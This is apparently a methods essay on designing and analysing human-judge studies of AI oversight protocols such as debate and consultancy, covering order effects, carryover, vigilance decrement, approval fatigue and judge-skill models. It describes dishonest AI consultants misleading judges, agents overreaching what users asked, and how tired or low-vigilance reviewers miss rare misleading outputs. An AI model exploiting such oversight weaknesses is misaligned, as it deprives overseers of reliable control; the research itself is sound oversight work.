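Greenwald describes a further problem, sensitization, in which people notice how the treatments differ and respond to what they think the researcher expects. A judge who alternates between debate and consultancy can easily guess that the study compares them. If she expects debate to do better, she may read debates more carefully. Researchers can't hide the number of experts, but they can avoid telling judges which protocol they hope will do better.

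### What counterbalancing cancels

The usual remedy for order effects is counterbalancing. Half the judges, chosen at random, start with debate then switch to consultancy, while the other half do the reverse. Suppose that without any practice, judges are right in 80% of debates and 70% of consultancies, and that a first block of either protocol adds six points to accuracy in the second. Judges are then right in 80% of debates when debate comes first and 86% when it comes second, for an average of 83%. For consultancy, the figures are 70% and 76%, for an average of 73%. The gap between the protocols is still ten points, and it would also stay the same if judges got tired and lost four points in every second block.

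Now suppose that practice with one protocol helps judges more than practice with the other. Judging debates first raises judges' accuracy in later consultancy from 70% to 80%, but judging consultancies first raises their accuracy in later debates only from 80% to 82%.

| Order | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, then consultancy | Debate: 80% | Consultancy: 80% |
| Consultancy, then debate | Consultancy: 70% | Debate: 82% |

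The balanced averages are 81% for debate and 75% for consultancy, so the study reports a gap of six points instead of ten. In general, if *D* and *C* are the accuracies of debate and consultancy without practice, $L_D$ is the lift that a block of debate gives to later consultancy, and $L_C$ is the lift that a block of consultancy gives to later debate, the measured gap is

$$(D - C) + \tfrac{1}{2}(L_C - L_D).$$

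The lifts would cancel if they were equal, but here they are 2 and 10 points, which reduces the measured gap from ten points to six. Adding judges would only make the six-point estimate more precise. Comparing the first blocks alone recovers the full ten points, because no judge has used another protocol by then.

Unequal lifts can occur even if debate taught judges nothing special. Senn and Hildebrand note that carryover is only one way in which the difference between treatments can change from one period to the next. Accuracy under consultancy may improve more with practice of any kind, since judges start with more errors to correct. If general practice removed a fifth of all errors, accuracy would rise from 80% to 84% under debate and from 70% to 76% under consultancy, and the counterbalanced gap would be nine points. The gap really would be smaller for practiced judges, at eight points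 instead of ten.

Researchers can tell these explanations apart by adding two groups that each use a single protocol for both blocks. If judges reach 80% in their second block of consultancy without seeing a debate, practice explains the improvement. If they reach only 72%, the other eight points came from having judged debates.

### When every judge follows the same order

Rahman and colleagues did not counterbalance the order of the protocols. All of their judges did consultancies first, and those the researchers kept then did debates. With the figures in the table above, this order would give 70% for consultancy and 82% for debate, a gap of 12 points, while the opposite order would give no gap.

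In the actual study, debate led by ten points. Judges had averaged 6.6 consultancies of about 11 minutes each, so a typical judge had more than an hour's practice with GPT-4o's arguments before the first debate. The team's statistical models account for differences between participants but not for order, and adding order wouldn't have helped because every consultancy came in the first phase and every debate in the second. The textbook chapter *Crossover trials* gives the example of a headache study in which all patients take drug A and then drug B. If the weather changes between the two periods, nobody can tell whether a difference in headaches is due to the weather or the drug.

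Judges probably didn't carry much knowledge about COVID-19 from consultancy into debate, though they may have learned how to read GPT-4o's arguments. The researchers matched claims to the survey questions each judge had answered, so a judge's claims were often related, and a consultancy about masks might have helped with a later debate about masks. But judges' accuracy before they saw any arguments barely rose between the two phases, and their initial confidence was no better calibrated. Their initial Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.266 before consultancy and 0.272 before debate.

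An analyst could look for that kind of learning by plotting consultancy accuracy against session number in the released data. A clear rise would suggest that practice explains part of debate's ten-point advantage. If accuracy stayed flat, general practice would be a less likely explanation, but carryover would still be possible, because judges might learn something in consultancy that only helps them once they have two sides to compare.

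### Arranging four protocols

Four protocols can be ordered in 24 ways, too many for a small group of judges to cover. A Latin square uses four of these orders, chosen so that each protocol appears once in every position. Greenwald suggests a three-by-three version for a study of how noise affects a motor task over three days. A Latin square balances general practice and fatigue, but the simplest one doesn't balance carryover. If the orders are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, protocol B comes directly after A in three of them, and A never comes directly after B.

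A Williams design, named after the statistician E. J. Williams, is a Latin square in which every protocol also directly follows every other protocol equally often. For the four protocols that Khan and colleagues used, it could look like this.

| Judges | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Interactive debate (A) | Interactive consultancy (B) | Static consultancy (D) | Static debate (C) |
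| Group 2 | Interactive consultancy (B) | Static debate (C) | Interactive debate (A) | Static consultancy (D) |
| Group 3 | Static debate (C) | Static consultancy (D) | Interactive consultancy (B) | Interactive debate (A) |
| Group 4 | Static consultancy (D) | Interactive debate (A) | Static debate (C) | Interactive consultancy (B) |

For four protocols, the first row of the square is A, B, D, C. Each new row moves every letter in the row above one step along the alphabet, with D becoming A. With an odd number of protocols, researchers need two such squares. They should assign judges to the rows at random, with the same number in each.

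A Williams design works well when a protocol affects only the block right after it and the analysis includes a term for that effect. Learning usually lasts longer than one block. Suppose, as before, that any earlier debate lifts consultancy by ten points and any earlier consultancy lifts debate by two. In this square, three-quarters of the consultancy blocks come after some kind of debate, and vice versa, so the simple averages are 81.5% for debate and 77.5% for consultancy. That is a gap of four points, compared with ten in the first blocks alone.

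Khan and colleagues used a Latin square to match questions to protocols, not to order the protocols. The matching differed for each judge, so no protocol got all the easy questions. The platform then randomized the order of each judge's questions, which spread the effects of practice and fatigue across the protocols. But every judge had already practiced all four protocols during training, so the study had no initial block in which judges knew only one.

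Its ten-point gap therefore describes judges who know both debate and consultancy. In the invented example, such judges might score 82% in debate and 80% in consultancy, a gap of two points. Khan and colleagues still found a ten-point gap, so carryover hadn't closed it, though it may have narrowed it. Carryover could also help explain why judges were equally accurate in interactive and static debates, since someone who has questioned debaters may read finished transcripts with the same questions in mind. This remains a guess because no judges saw only one kind of debate.

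### Why a rest period doesn't solve it

In drug trials, researchers often wait between treatments until the first drug has left the body. Greenwald warns that spacing treatments out works only to the extent that their effects are temporary. Athabasca University's *Advantages and Disadvantages of Within-Subjects Designs* gives the example of people who learn deep breathing. They may keep doing it automatically, even when a researcher tells them not to, so it makes little sense to put them in the control condition next.

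A break between protocols is worthwhile because it reduces fatigue, but it probably won't clear what a judge has learned the way it would clear a drug. After two weeks off, she may have forgotten the plots of the stories, but she will probably remember that consultants leave things out. She may also forget some lessons sooner than others, in which case the break changes the size of the carryover without removing it.

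### Why a test for carryover doesn't solve it

Using a test for unequal carryover to decide which data to analyze can make confidence intervals misleading. In this two-stage procedure, researchers run a counterbalanced study and test whether carryover was unequal. They use all the data if the test finds nothing, and only the first blocks if it finds something. Statisticians once widely accepted this procedure for medical trials. *The performance of a two-stage analysis of ABAB/BABA crossover trials* (2011) recounts that Peter Freeman found in 1989 that an interval that should contain the true difference 95% of the time could do so far less often.

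The test often misses carryover that matters. In the earlier study of 20 judges, ten start on each protocol, and each judge makes 20 judgments under each. With the unequal lifts in the example, judges who start with debate average 80% over both blocks, and judges who start with consultancy average 76%. Because the test compares two small groups of different people, it would detect this four-point difference only about one time in five, even with a lenient 10% threshold for significance. The rest of the time, the researchers would conclude that carryover wasn't a problem and report the distorted gap.

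The procedure also misleads when there is no carryover. Suppose that debate and consultancy are equally good, but the judges who start with debate are, by chance, more skilled. Their higher scores in both blocks can look like carryover, so the researchers analyze only the first blocks. Debate then seems better because the more skilled judges used it in their first block. In the 20-judge study, the test would falsely detect carryover 10% of the time. In those cases, the first blocks would show a significant difference between the protocols about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

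Comparing first blocks is sound if researchers plan to do it whatever the results, but not if they do it only after a test has picked out the studies with unusually lopsided groups. Freeman recommended a Bayesian analysis by Andy Grieve, which lets researchers weigh how plausible carryover is without first deciding whether it is present. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, uses a simple simulation to show why the two-stage procedure is unacceptable, and complains that people still use it more than 30 years after Freeman's paper.

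### Choosing a design

Greenwald's advice on practice fits oversight studies well. Researchers who want to compare treatments for unpracticed people need a between-subjects design, because people have already had practice by their second treatment. To compare treatments for highly practiced people, they can train everyone until performance levels off and then give all the treatments in counterbalanced order. To see how the difference between treatments changes with practice, they should keep each person under one treatment and measure performance repeatedly.

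When carryover is likely and recruits are plentiful, each judge should use only one protocol, so that all the data count as first-period data. Debate and consultancy probably belong in this category, because much of what judges learn about misleading quotations applies to both. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 80% accuracy from 70%, researchers need about 580 people making one judgment each, or about 58 judges making 20 each if each judge's results are modestly correlated with one another. Judges who are willing to stay can then do an extra block under the other protocol, which would measure carryover without affecting the main result.

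When a study has few judges and is about practiced ones, each judge should train on all the protocols and then use them all in random order. Mixing protocols item by item is better than using each in a long block, because general practice and fatigue then affect every protocol about equally. Researchers should describe the result as the gap between protocols for people who know all of them, since the gap could be different for people who have used only one.

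These studies also need a planned first-period comparison, which has to take place before training is complete. Researchers can randomly assign each judge to one protocol, teach only that protocol, and collect a first block of test items. Judges should learn the other protocols and begin the mixed test only after that block. This comparison is no longer possible if the instructions or practice items introduce every protocol at the start, as Khan and colleagues' training did. Michael and colleagues could not make it either, because their judges already had months of experience with debates when consultancy began.

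With 20 judges and 20 items each, the first-period gap has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is only a rough check on the main result. But if debate leads by 25 points in the first block and by two in the mixed test, either carryover or general practice has closed most of the gap. Keeping a few judges on one protocol throughout would help show which.

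## Fatigue, lapses of attention and drifting standards

Random order spreads tiredness evenly across protocols, which keeps it from biasing comparisons between them. Each protocol's accuracy figure still depends on the study's mix of fresh and tired judging. Judges can also get worse for reasons that have little to do with tiredness.

A judge who tires during a session makes more mistakes on later items and spends less time on them. Shorter times alone are weak evidence of fatigue, because practice also makes people faster. If fatigue caused the mistakes, accuracy should recover by the next morning.

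Someone who monitors a long run of mostly sound answers may miss the rare misleading one. The share of misleading answers she catches then falls, but her overall accuracy barely changes because misleading answers are so rare.

A judge's standard can also drift over weeks. If she calls half of a set of answers misleading in March but only 40% of an equivalent set in May, her response bias (how readily she calls an answer misleading) has changed. She may be as alert as ever, and rest won't restore her old standard.

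### Inattention and early stopping in debate studies

Inattention contributed to 38% of the wrong judgments in Michael and colleagues' human debates and 25% of those in Khan and colleagues' debates. In consultancy, the figures were 20% and 11%. The higher rates in debate don't mean that debates make people less attentive, because Michael and colleagues counted a judge as inattentive for missing a clear argument from the honest side, and a judge facing a dishonest consultant hears no such argument.

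None of these figures establishes fatigue, because the researchers didn't report when in a session the errors occurred. The percentages in Michael and colleagues' study are consistent with lapses in 9 of 24 wrongly judged debates, and all nine could have happened at the start of a session. The counts also leave out lapses that didn't lead to a wrong final judgment. In the debate about "The Cool War", the judge complained after the opening speeches that one debater's evidence hadn't mentioned arms, although the quotation included "a cache of small arms". The judge leaned towards the wrong answer, noticed the mistake in the next round, and eventually chose correctly. If the judge had stopped after one round, the researchers would have counted the debate as an error under both inattention and early stopping.

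Judges who chose the wrong answer had often stopped early. They decided after one round in 25% of the wrongly judged debates and 8% of the wrongly judged consultancies. In another 8% of those debates and 4% of those consultancies, the judge switched to the other answer and ended the session immediately, so nobody could reply to the new reasoning.

A tired judge might end a debate early, but so might a fresh one who feels sure. Judges earned an hourly wage, so they had no financial reason to hurry. The scoring rule also rewarded continuing, since a judge who was 90% confident would gain from another round if it justified raising that to just 92%. The rule didn't count the effort of judging another round, which could deter even a judge in the first debate of the day.

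Fixing the length of a debate doesn't guarantee that judges pay attention. Khan and colleagues used three rounds partly to prevent early stopping, but their judges still misread debates or missed key evidence. In about 4% of the wrong debate judgments, the judge accidentally selected one answer when their written explanation supported the other.

An analyst looking for fatigue would need the time of every judgment and its position in that day's work. Khan and colleagues randomized question order, which would help because later questions weren't systematically harder. However, if judges choose when to stop, the longest sessions will come from people who tire slowly. A new study could avoid this by randomly assigning session lengths. It would need about 390 independent judgments from early in sessions and 390 from late in sessions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 84%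 to 76%.

### Watching for rare events

Research on long monitoring goes back to Norman Mackworth's experiments, published in 1948. People watched a pointer step around a clock face for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. After the first half hour, they missed more of them. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement and are still studying its causes. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) applies the idea to tests of language models and cites a 2025 computational model of the decrement.

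*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments used brief signals, while a radiologist examines an image that stays in view until she moves on. A judge who can reread a debate transcript is in a similar position to the radiologist, but someone watching an AI agent's actions scroll past is closer to the observers in Mackworth's clock experiment.

Rarity makes people miss targets even when the targets stay in view. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same pattern with road hazards, mammograms and skin lesions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*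 reports that radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible too, so professional training does not remove the effect.

According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people miss targets more often when targets are rare, but they also raise fewer false alarms and answer "absent" sooner. Much of the change is therefore in how much evidence they want before reporting a target. They also look at fewer objects in each image, so they never look directly at some targets. In some tasks, part of the effect is a motor habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes people who get so used to answering "absent" that they respond before they have finished looking. An oversight study could check for this by letting judges take back an answer.

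### When only one answer in a thousand is wrong

Most consultancy studies make half the answers wrong. This is efficient, but it can greatly overstate how many wrong answers the same judges would catch in real work. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity (*d′*) of 2 and wants to be right as often as possible. When half the answers are wrong, she should reject any answer that looks more likely to be wrong than correct. She will then catch 84% of the wrong answers and reject 16% of the correct ones.

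If she uses the same threshold on 1,000 real answers of which one is misleading, she will raise about 160 false alarms. She, or her employer, will probably decide that she is too suspicious. In general, if a share *π* of answers is misleading, a judge who wants the fewest mistakes should reject an answer only when the evidence favours "misleading" by more than

$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

to one. At one in a thousand, that is 999 to one, and this judge would catch fewer than 1% of the misleading answers. She would still be right 99.9% of the time, without any fatigue or loss of skill.

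People probably don't shift that far, since Wolfe's participants still found 70% of targets at 1% prevalence. If missing a misleading answer is 999 times as harmful as rejecting a sound one, the judge should keep her original threshold and accept the false alarms. Researchers should therefore tell judges how serious each mistake is. An accuracy score that counts both mistakes equally would undermine that instruction.

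A study can't easily reproduce the real rate of misleading answers. At one in a thousand, judges would have to make 50,000 judgments to see 50 misleading answers. The researchers could instead randomly assign judges to sets in which 50%, 10% or 2% of answers are misleading, and use the same misleading answers in each. The 2% condition needs 2,500 judgments to include 50 misleading answers. If detection falls steadily from the 50% condition to the 2% condition, the detection rate measured at 50% is clearly too optimistic for real use, though the lower rates won't show exactly what happens at one in a thousand.

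Debate changes the problem because one of the two answers is always wrong. But if one debater always defends an AI system's first answer, and that answer is nearly always right, judges may learn to side with that debater without reading closely.

### People who approve an agent's actions

A user who must approve each of an AI agent's actions is in a similar position to an airport screener. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of "oversight saturation", in which people become so worn down by repeated requests that they approve them by reflex, possibly long before a failure reveals the problem. This effect is plausible, but few experiments have followed people long enough to observe it.

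*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) had 80 volunteers make 12 approval decisions each. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) gave 48 people seven trials in sessions of about 15 minutes, and only one of the seven was free of errors. *DoubleAgents* (2025) studied 10 people over two consecutive days. These designs can compare interfaces, but they can't show how someone reviews an agent's work after a month. The most direct evidence of a decline within a session comes from Anthropic's study of planted dangerous commands, in which testers did worse late in long sessions.

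People also approve things they shouldn't even when they haven't been working for long. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise 18 actions by a simulated agent, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action individually. Another set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

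The second group mostly chose "ask", so its members still faced about 11 requests each, compared with 18 for the first group. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach, whereas they should have blocked more if fewer requests made people more careful. The reported figures imply that 148 of the second group's 245 overreaching actions went ahead, 133 of them because a person had approved them at the time. The first group, which decided on each action individually, still let through about 40% of the overreach.

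The result shows that a high approval rate isn't a reliable sign of fatigue, because these people had only 18 actions to supervise. The groups differed in several ways besides the number of requests, so the comparison can't establish whether fewer requests make people careless.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found no single behaviour that consistently marked either effective or ineffective oversight. The people interviewed adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, and their interest and confidence in the AI. Some didn't notice at the time that they were checking less, and one said that even a long interaction could be mindless.

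If scrutiny does fall with volume, sending a reviewer more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a model of a reviewer who tires, not a human study. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, ten of them dangerous. If a filter passes on 50 actions, including nine of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer stays fresh enough to catch 80% of those nine, she stops about seven. If she reviews all 500 and catches only half of the dangerous ones, she stops five. Whether a real system should filter this heavily depends on how quickly people tire, which the human studies haven't measured.

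### Tracking a standard with anchor items

Researchers can't detect drift from a judge's ordinary verdicts alone, because the items or the AI model may have changed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how often people overrule an agent over time, but that rate should also fall if the agent improves. To detect drift, researchers need anchor items, which have known answers and stay equally difficult throughout the study.

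For consultancy, anchors should be finished transcripts, since a live consultant's behavior could change during the study. Half should defend the wrong answer. Judges shouldn't be able to tell anchors from other items, and they shouldn't learn the correct answers. For an eight-week study, researchers could prepare 80 transcripts and give each judge ten new ones a week, in an order that differs between judges. This is better than giving a judge the same transcript twice, which would keep the difficulty constant, but she may remember her first verdict.

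If a judge gets eight of her ten anchors right in the first week and six in the last, that is weak evidence that anything has changed. A judge with a constant 70% chance of being right on each anchor would show a drop at least that large about 23% of the time. Among 20 such judges, four or five would appear to have declined, and if a researcher retrained them, their scores would probably recover by chance.

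Suppose that 20 judges each judge ten transcripts a week, and that they average eight right in the first week and six in the last. Their combined score falls from 160 correct out of 200 to 120, a drop of 20 percentage points with a margin of error of about 9. If their accuracy had not changed, a drop that large would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 studies. This calculation assumes that the researchers rotated the transcripts. If everyone judged the same ten in the first week and another ten in the last, a few hard transcripts in the last set could explain the drop.

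Accuracy still doesn't show what went wrong. The 20 judges saw 100 misleading and 100 sound anchors each week, and several patterns of error could produce 120 correct answers.

| Week | Misleading anchors caught | Sound anchors accepted | *d′* | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 80 | 1.68 | Starting point |
| Last | 60 | 60 | 0.51 | Judges have become less able to tell the answers apart, perhaps through inattention |
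| Last | 21 | 99 | 1.52 | Judges have become much more trusting |
| Last | 99 | 21 | 1.52 | Judges have become much more suspicious |

Breaks may help in the second row. In the last two rows, the judges need to review the standard together, using examples.

A smaller drift can barely change accuracy. If the judges' sensitivity stays at 1.68 but they become slightly more trusting, they might catch 70 misleading anchors and accept 88 sound ones. Their accuracy falls only from 80% to 79%, but they miss 50% more misleading answers. The share of anchors they call misleading falls from 50% to 41%, so researchers should plot that rate as well.

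Drift isn't always a mistake. Michael and colleagues' judges came to decide against anyone caught in an obvious lie, which may have been sensible given what they had learned about the debaters. Standards may also shift with the mix of items. Psychologists have found that people sometimes widen a category as clear examples of it become rarer, so judges who see few blatant lies may start to call mild exaggerations misleading. This shift would be the opposite of the baggage screeners', and researchers can't assume in advance which effect will be stronger.

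If judges handle 40 items a week, ten anchors take up a quarter of their time. Four would take a tenth, and 20 judges would still provide 80 anchor judgments a week, enough to detect a large change in the group but not a small one.

### What countermeasures cost

The simplest protection against tiredness is to limit the length of sessions and require breaks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends rotating people between tasks and splitting long jobs into shifts. These measures slow the work, because judges who return to a half-finished debate have to reread it, and someone who takes over from a colleague may not know why an earlier question mattered. Results from rested judges will also overstate how well judges would perform on eight-hour shifts, if that is what an employer plans. Researchers can randomly assign some judges to five items per session and others to ten, then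 check whether judgments on the second five are worse. If they aren't, a strict limit wastes time.

Requiring a minimum number of rounds could keep judges from stopping too early. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round after the first, and another whenever the judge changes sides. About eight of the 24 debates that their judges got wrong ended after the first round or just after the judge changed sides. If the rule had corrected half of those eight, accuracy would have risen from 84% to 87%. However, the rule would add work to debates that the judge would have got right anyway, and each extra round reveals more of the hidden story. A longer debate also gives the dishonest side more chances to mislead the judge. In Khan and colleagues' tests with AI judges, GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after two rounds. People may handle longer debates better, and 44% of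 the human judges who answered the survey said more than three rounds would be useful.

Hidden checks are items with known answers that researchers mix into real work to catch lapses. Some airport scanners insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tell the screener that the threat was a test. Such checks let researchers measure detection when real threats are too rare to provide enough data, and they may keep people alert. But they also change what the study measures. If one in 1,000 real answers is misleading and researchers add 20 misleading checks for every 1,000 real answers, about 95% of the misleading answers judges see will be planted, so judges may get good at spotting whatever the planted ones have in common.

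The evidence on whether such checks improve detection is discouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve sensitivity over double screening. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven remedies that Wolfe's team tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection of rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. Payment might help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards made people faster and more accurate at finding rare targets, though rarity still affected them more than reward did. An oversight study that pays extra for each misleading answer caught should also charge for false alarms, or judges can earn more by rejecting everything.

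In most studies, researchers can reasonably use hidden checks to measure lapses without relying on them to prevent lapses. They should tell judges at the start that some items are checks, since people who find out later may feel tricked. They should also decide beforehand what to do about judges who fail the checks, since removing judges changes whom the results describe.

### Judges who ask a chatbot

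A bored or tired judge can now paste the transcript into a chatbot and submit its verdict. The study then measures the chatbot's judgment instead of the judge's, and the usual signs of inattention may not appear. Khan and colleagues required a written explanation for every judgment, which in late 2023 was decent evidence that someone had read the debate, but a chatbot can now write one in seconds. Judges who use the same chatbot will also tend to agree with one another, so a filter based on agreement could favour them over judges who read the debates themselves.

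When judges secretly use a chatbot, the effect on results depends on the chatbot and the protocol. In Khan and colleagues' study, AI judges were right in 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies, compared with 88% and 78% for human judges. If the human judges had secretly passed one judgment in five to such a model, their accuracy would have been about 86% in debate and 73% in consultancy, and the gap between the protocols would have grown from 10 points to about 12 from cheating alone. A stronger chatbot could instead raise accuracy in both protocols.

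A judge's use of a chatbot could also remove the knowledge gap the study depends on. The stories Michael and colleagues used are in the public domain, and the researchers thought GPT-4 had probably been trained on them. A judge who asks a chatbot about "The Cool War" may get the plot as well as a verdict. Private or newly written stories would prevent this, but they cost much more than an existing dataset.

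Blocking copy and paste stops only casual cheating, because judges can photograph the screen. Supervised sessions are more effective but expensive, and recording everything on a judge's computer invades their privacy. A cheaper check is to call judges occasionally and ask them to talk through a recent verdict with the transcript in front of them. Honest judges will forget some details, so researchers should investigate a poor answer further before dismissing anyone. Researchers can also ask all judges at the end of the study whether they used AI, and promise that the answer won't affect their pay.

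Banning AI tools may be the wrong rule if real overseers will have AI help. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that people who don't use AI tools will fall behind, and reviewers at work will feel the same pressure to use them. In that case, researchers can give a random half of the judges the same chatbot, record what they ask it, and compare them with supervised judges who work without it. They should also report the chatbot's accuracy when it works alone, as a baseline.

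## Modeling judge skill and reporting experience

Most oversight studies collect many judgments from a few people, who gain experience as they work. Researchers who analyze the judgments as though each came from a different person will overstate the precision of their results. If they also leave experience out of the analysis, they may attribute improvements to a protocol that actually came from practice.

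### What 953 judgments are worth

A judge who thinks a verified quotation proves whatever claim it accompanies will repeat that mistake across debates. Researchers therefore learn less about people in general from that judge's fortieth judgment than from a single judgment by a new judge.

The within-judge correlation, *ρ*, measures how much one person's judgments resemble one another. In the main test by Khan and colleagues, judges chose the wrong answer 161 times out of 953, so overall accuracy was 83%. Suppose *ρ* is 0.05. A judge who got one item right then has an 84% chance of getting another right, while a judge who got it wrong has a 79% chance. The difference is small, but each judge gave about 45 judgments, and the effect accumulates. If *n* judgments come from judges who each made *m* of them, the effective sample size for overall accuracy is

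$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If we assume a correlation of 0.05 between judgments by the same judge, 953 judgments from 21 judges are equivalent to about 300 independent ones. The margin of error for overall accuracy is then about 4.3 percentage points, not the 2.4 that 953 independent judgments would give. With a correlation of 0.02, the judgments would be equivalent to about 500 independent ones, and with 0.10, only about 175.

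Adding judges helps much more than giving the same judges more items. Doubling each judge's workload would raise the effective sample size from about 300 to 350, while doubling the number of judges would raise it to about 600. However many items the 21 judges completed, they could never provide more information about overall accuracy than 420 independent judgments (21 divided by 0.05).

Judgments of the same question can also resemble one another. The test had only 47 questions, each judged about 20 times. If those judgments had a correlation of 0.05 too, the effective sample size would fall to about 230. One result suggests shared errors were not a large problem. When Khan and colleagues pooled several judges' answers to each question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Six judges with independent errors would reach about 99% by simple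 majority, so nearly all the judges can have been wrong on only a few questions. However, each judge read a different transcript, so the voting may have corrected debaters' mistakes as well as judges'.

Clustering adds much less uncertainty to a comparison between two protocols if every judge uses both, because each judge's general skill cancels out. If it cancels completely, the ten-point gap between debate and consultancy in this test has a margin of error of just under 5 points. If half the judges had used only debate and the other half only consultancy, the margin would have been over 8 points.

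The study tested the gap separately for finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and live sessions (p = 0.048). The live-session result is so close to the usual threshold of 0.05 that accounting differently for variation among judges or questions could make it non-significant.

### A model with a term for each judge

Michael and colleagues checked their main result with a mixed-effects logistic model. A logistic model adds up effects on a scale called log odds, then converts the total into a probability. Zero on this scale means 50%, and positive numbers mean more than 50%. The model is mixed because some of its effects are the same for everyone and others vary from judge to judge. With slightly simplified notation, the probability that judge *j* is correct in setting *s* is

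$$p_{\text{correct}}(s,j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_s+u_j+u_{sj})}}.$$

The intercept, $\beta_0$, describes a typical judge in human debate. Its estimate is 1.8, which converts to 86%.

The setting effect, $\beta_s$, is the change in a typical judge's log-odds of being correct when moving from human debate to another setting. For human consultancy it is −0.7, which lowers the log-odds to 1.1, or a 75% chance of being correct. A typical judge makes about six correct judgments for every mistake in debate, and three in consultancy.

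The term $u_j$ is the judge's general skill compared with the typical judge. Its estimated variance is 0.2, so its standard deviation is about 0.45. In human debate, a judge one standard deviation below typical would be right 79% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation above would be right 90%.

The last term, $u_{sj}$, is how much better or worse a judge does in a given setting than their general skill would predict. Its variance is 0.3 for human consultancy, 0.6 for AI debate and 2.8 for AI consultancy. If this term is unrelated to general skill, its variance can be added to the variance of general skill, which gives the following percentages.

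| Setting | One standard deviation below | Typical judge | One standard deviation above | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 79% | 86% | 90% | 84% |
| Human consultancy | 60% | 75% | 86% | 74% |
| AI debate | 60% | 79% | 90% | 78% |
| AI consultancy | 52% | 86% | 97% | 80% |

The AI consultancy row shows why the typical judge's accuracy shouldn't be reported as the average. The typical judge is 86% accurate, and other judges can be at most 14 points better but far worse, so a wide spread pulls the average down. The estimates imply an average of about 77%, which is closer to the measured 80%. The spread is very uncertain because there were only about four AI consultancies per participant.

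The estimates also suggest that comparing the same judge across protocols removes only part of the differences between judges. In human consultancy, 0.3 of the total variance of 0.5 is specific to that setting, so subtracting a judge's debate score would not remove it. The model can't show whether judges vary less in another setting than in human debate, because it uses human debate as its reference and sets the setting-specific variance there to zero.

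After adjusting for differences between judges, the difference between human debate and human consultancy has a p-value of 0.0487. If this comes from a standard test, the effect of −0.7 has a 95% interval from about −1.4 to just below zero. A typical judge's accuracy in consultancy could then be from 60% to almost 86%. The result agrees with the simpler test of the two percentages (p = 0.04), but it's too close to the 0.05 threshold to be conclusive.

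The model has no terms for experience, the question or the expert, even though a persuasive consultant can lower the accuracy of every judge they meet. Michael and colleagues separately checked whether outcomes varied less within a question than across the whole dataset, and found little sign that they did. That check couldn't reveal much, because the dataset averaged about 1.5 human debates per question.

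### Adding experience to the model

The model needs two counts for each judgment: how many items the judge had already completed under any protocol, and how many under the current one. Somebody who has judged 30 debates and no consultancies is experienced by the first count but a novice in consultancy by the second. For a study of debate and consultancy, an extended model could be

$$\text{log odds} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 S + \beta_4 CG + \beta_5 CS + u_j + v_jC + w_q.$$

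Here *C* is 1 for consultancy and 0 for debate. *G* is the base-2 logarithm of one plus the number of earlier items under either protocol, and *S* is the same but counts only earlier items under the current protocol. Using logarithms assumes that practice helps most at the beginning.

| Term | Meaning | Can about 20 judges show it? |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_0$ | How well a typical novice does in debate | Yes, if researchers count from each judge's very first item |
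| $\beta_1$ | How much harder or easier consultancy is for a novice | Roughly, if half the judges start with each protocol |
| $\beta_2$ | How much each doubling of experience helps in debate, whichever protocol it came from | Not separately from $\beta_3$ if judges mix the protocols |
| $\beta_3$ | How much more it helps if the experience was also in debate | Not separately from $\beta_2$ if judges mix the protocols |
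| $\beta_4$ | How much more, or less, general experience helps in consultancy | No, unless the difference is very large |
| $\beta_5$ | How much more, or less, experience with the same protocol helps in consultancy | No, unless the difference is very large |
| $u_j$ and $v_j$ | A judge's general skill, and their particular strength or weakness in consultancy | The overall spread roughly, the consultancy part poorly |
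| $w_q$ | How easy a question is | Yes, if many judges answer each question |

Suppose that $\beta_0$ is 1.1, $\beta_1$ is −0.7, $\beta_2$ is 0.06, $\beta_3$ is 0.08, $\beta_4$ is 0.04 and $\beta_5$ is zero. A typical novice is then right in 75% of debates and 60% of consultancies. After 31 debates, both counts equal 5 on the logarithmic scale, and the judge is right in 86% of debates. The same judge has a 71% chance of being right in a first consultancy, while a judge who had practiced on 31 consultancies instead would have a 79% chance. Researchers who trained every judge on debate alone would therefore report a gap of 15 points between the protocols, while researchers who trained each judge on the protocol used in the test would report a gap of 7 points.

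A study with 20 judges could barely detect this much learning. If each judge completed 40 items, with experience counted from the first, the combined gain of 0.14 per doubling would have a margin of error of about 0.14. Reliably detecting the 0.04 difference between the protocols would take roughly a hundred times as many judgments. Researchers also can't expect to measure how fast each judge learns, because the margin of error for one judge's rate would be about 0.6 per doubling.

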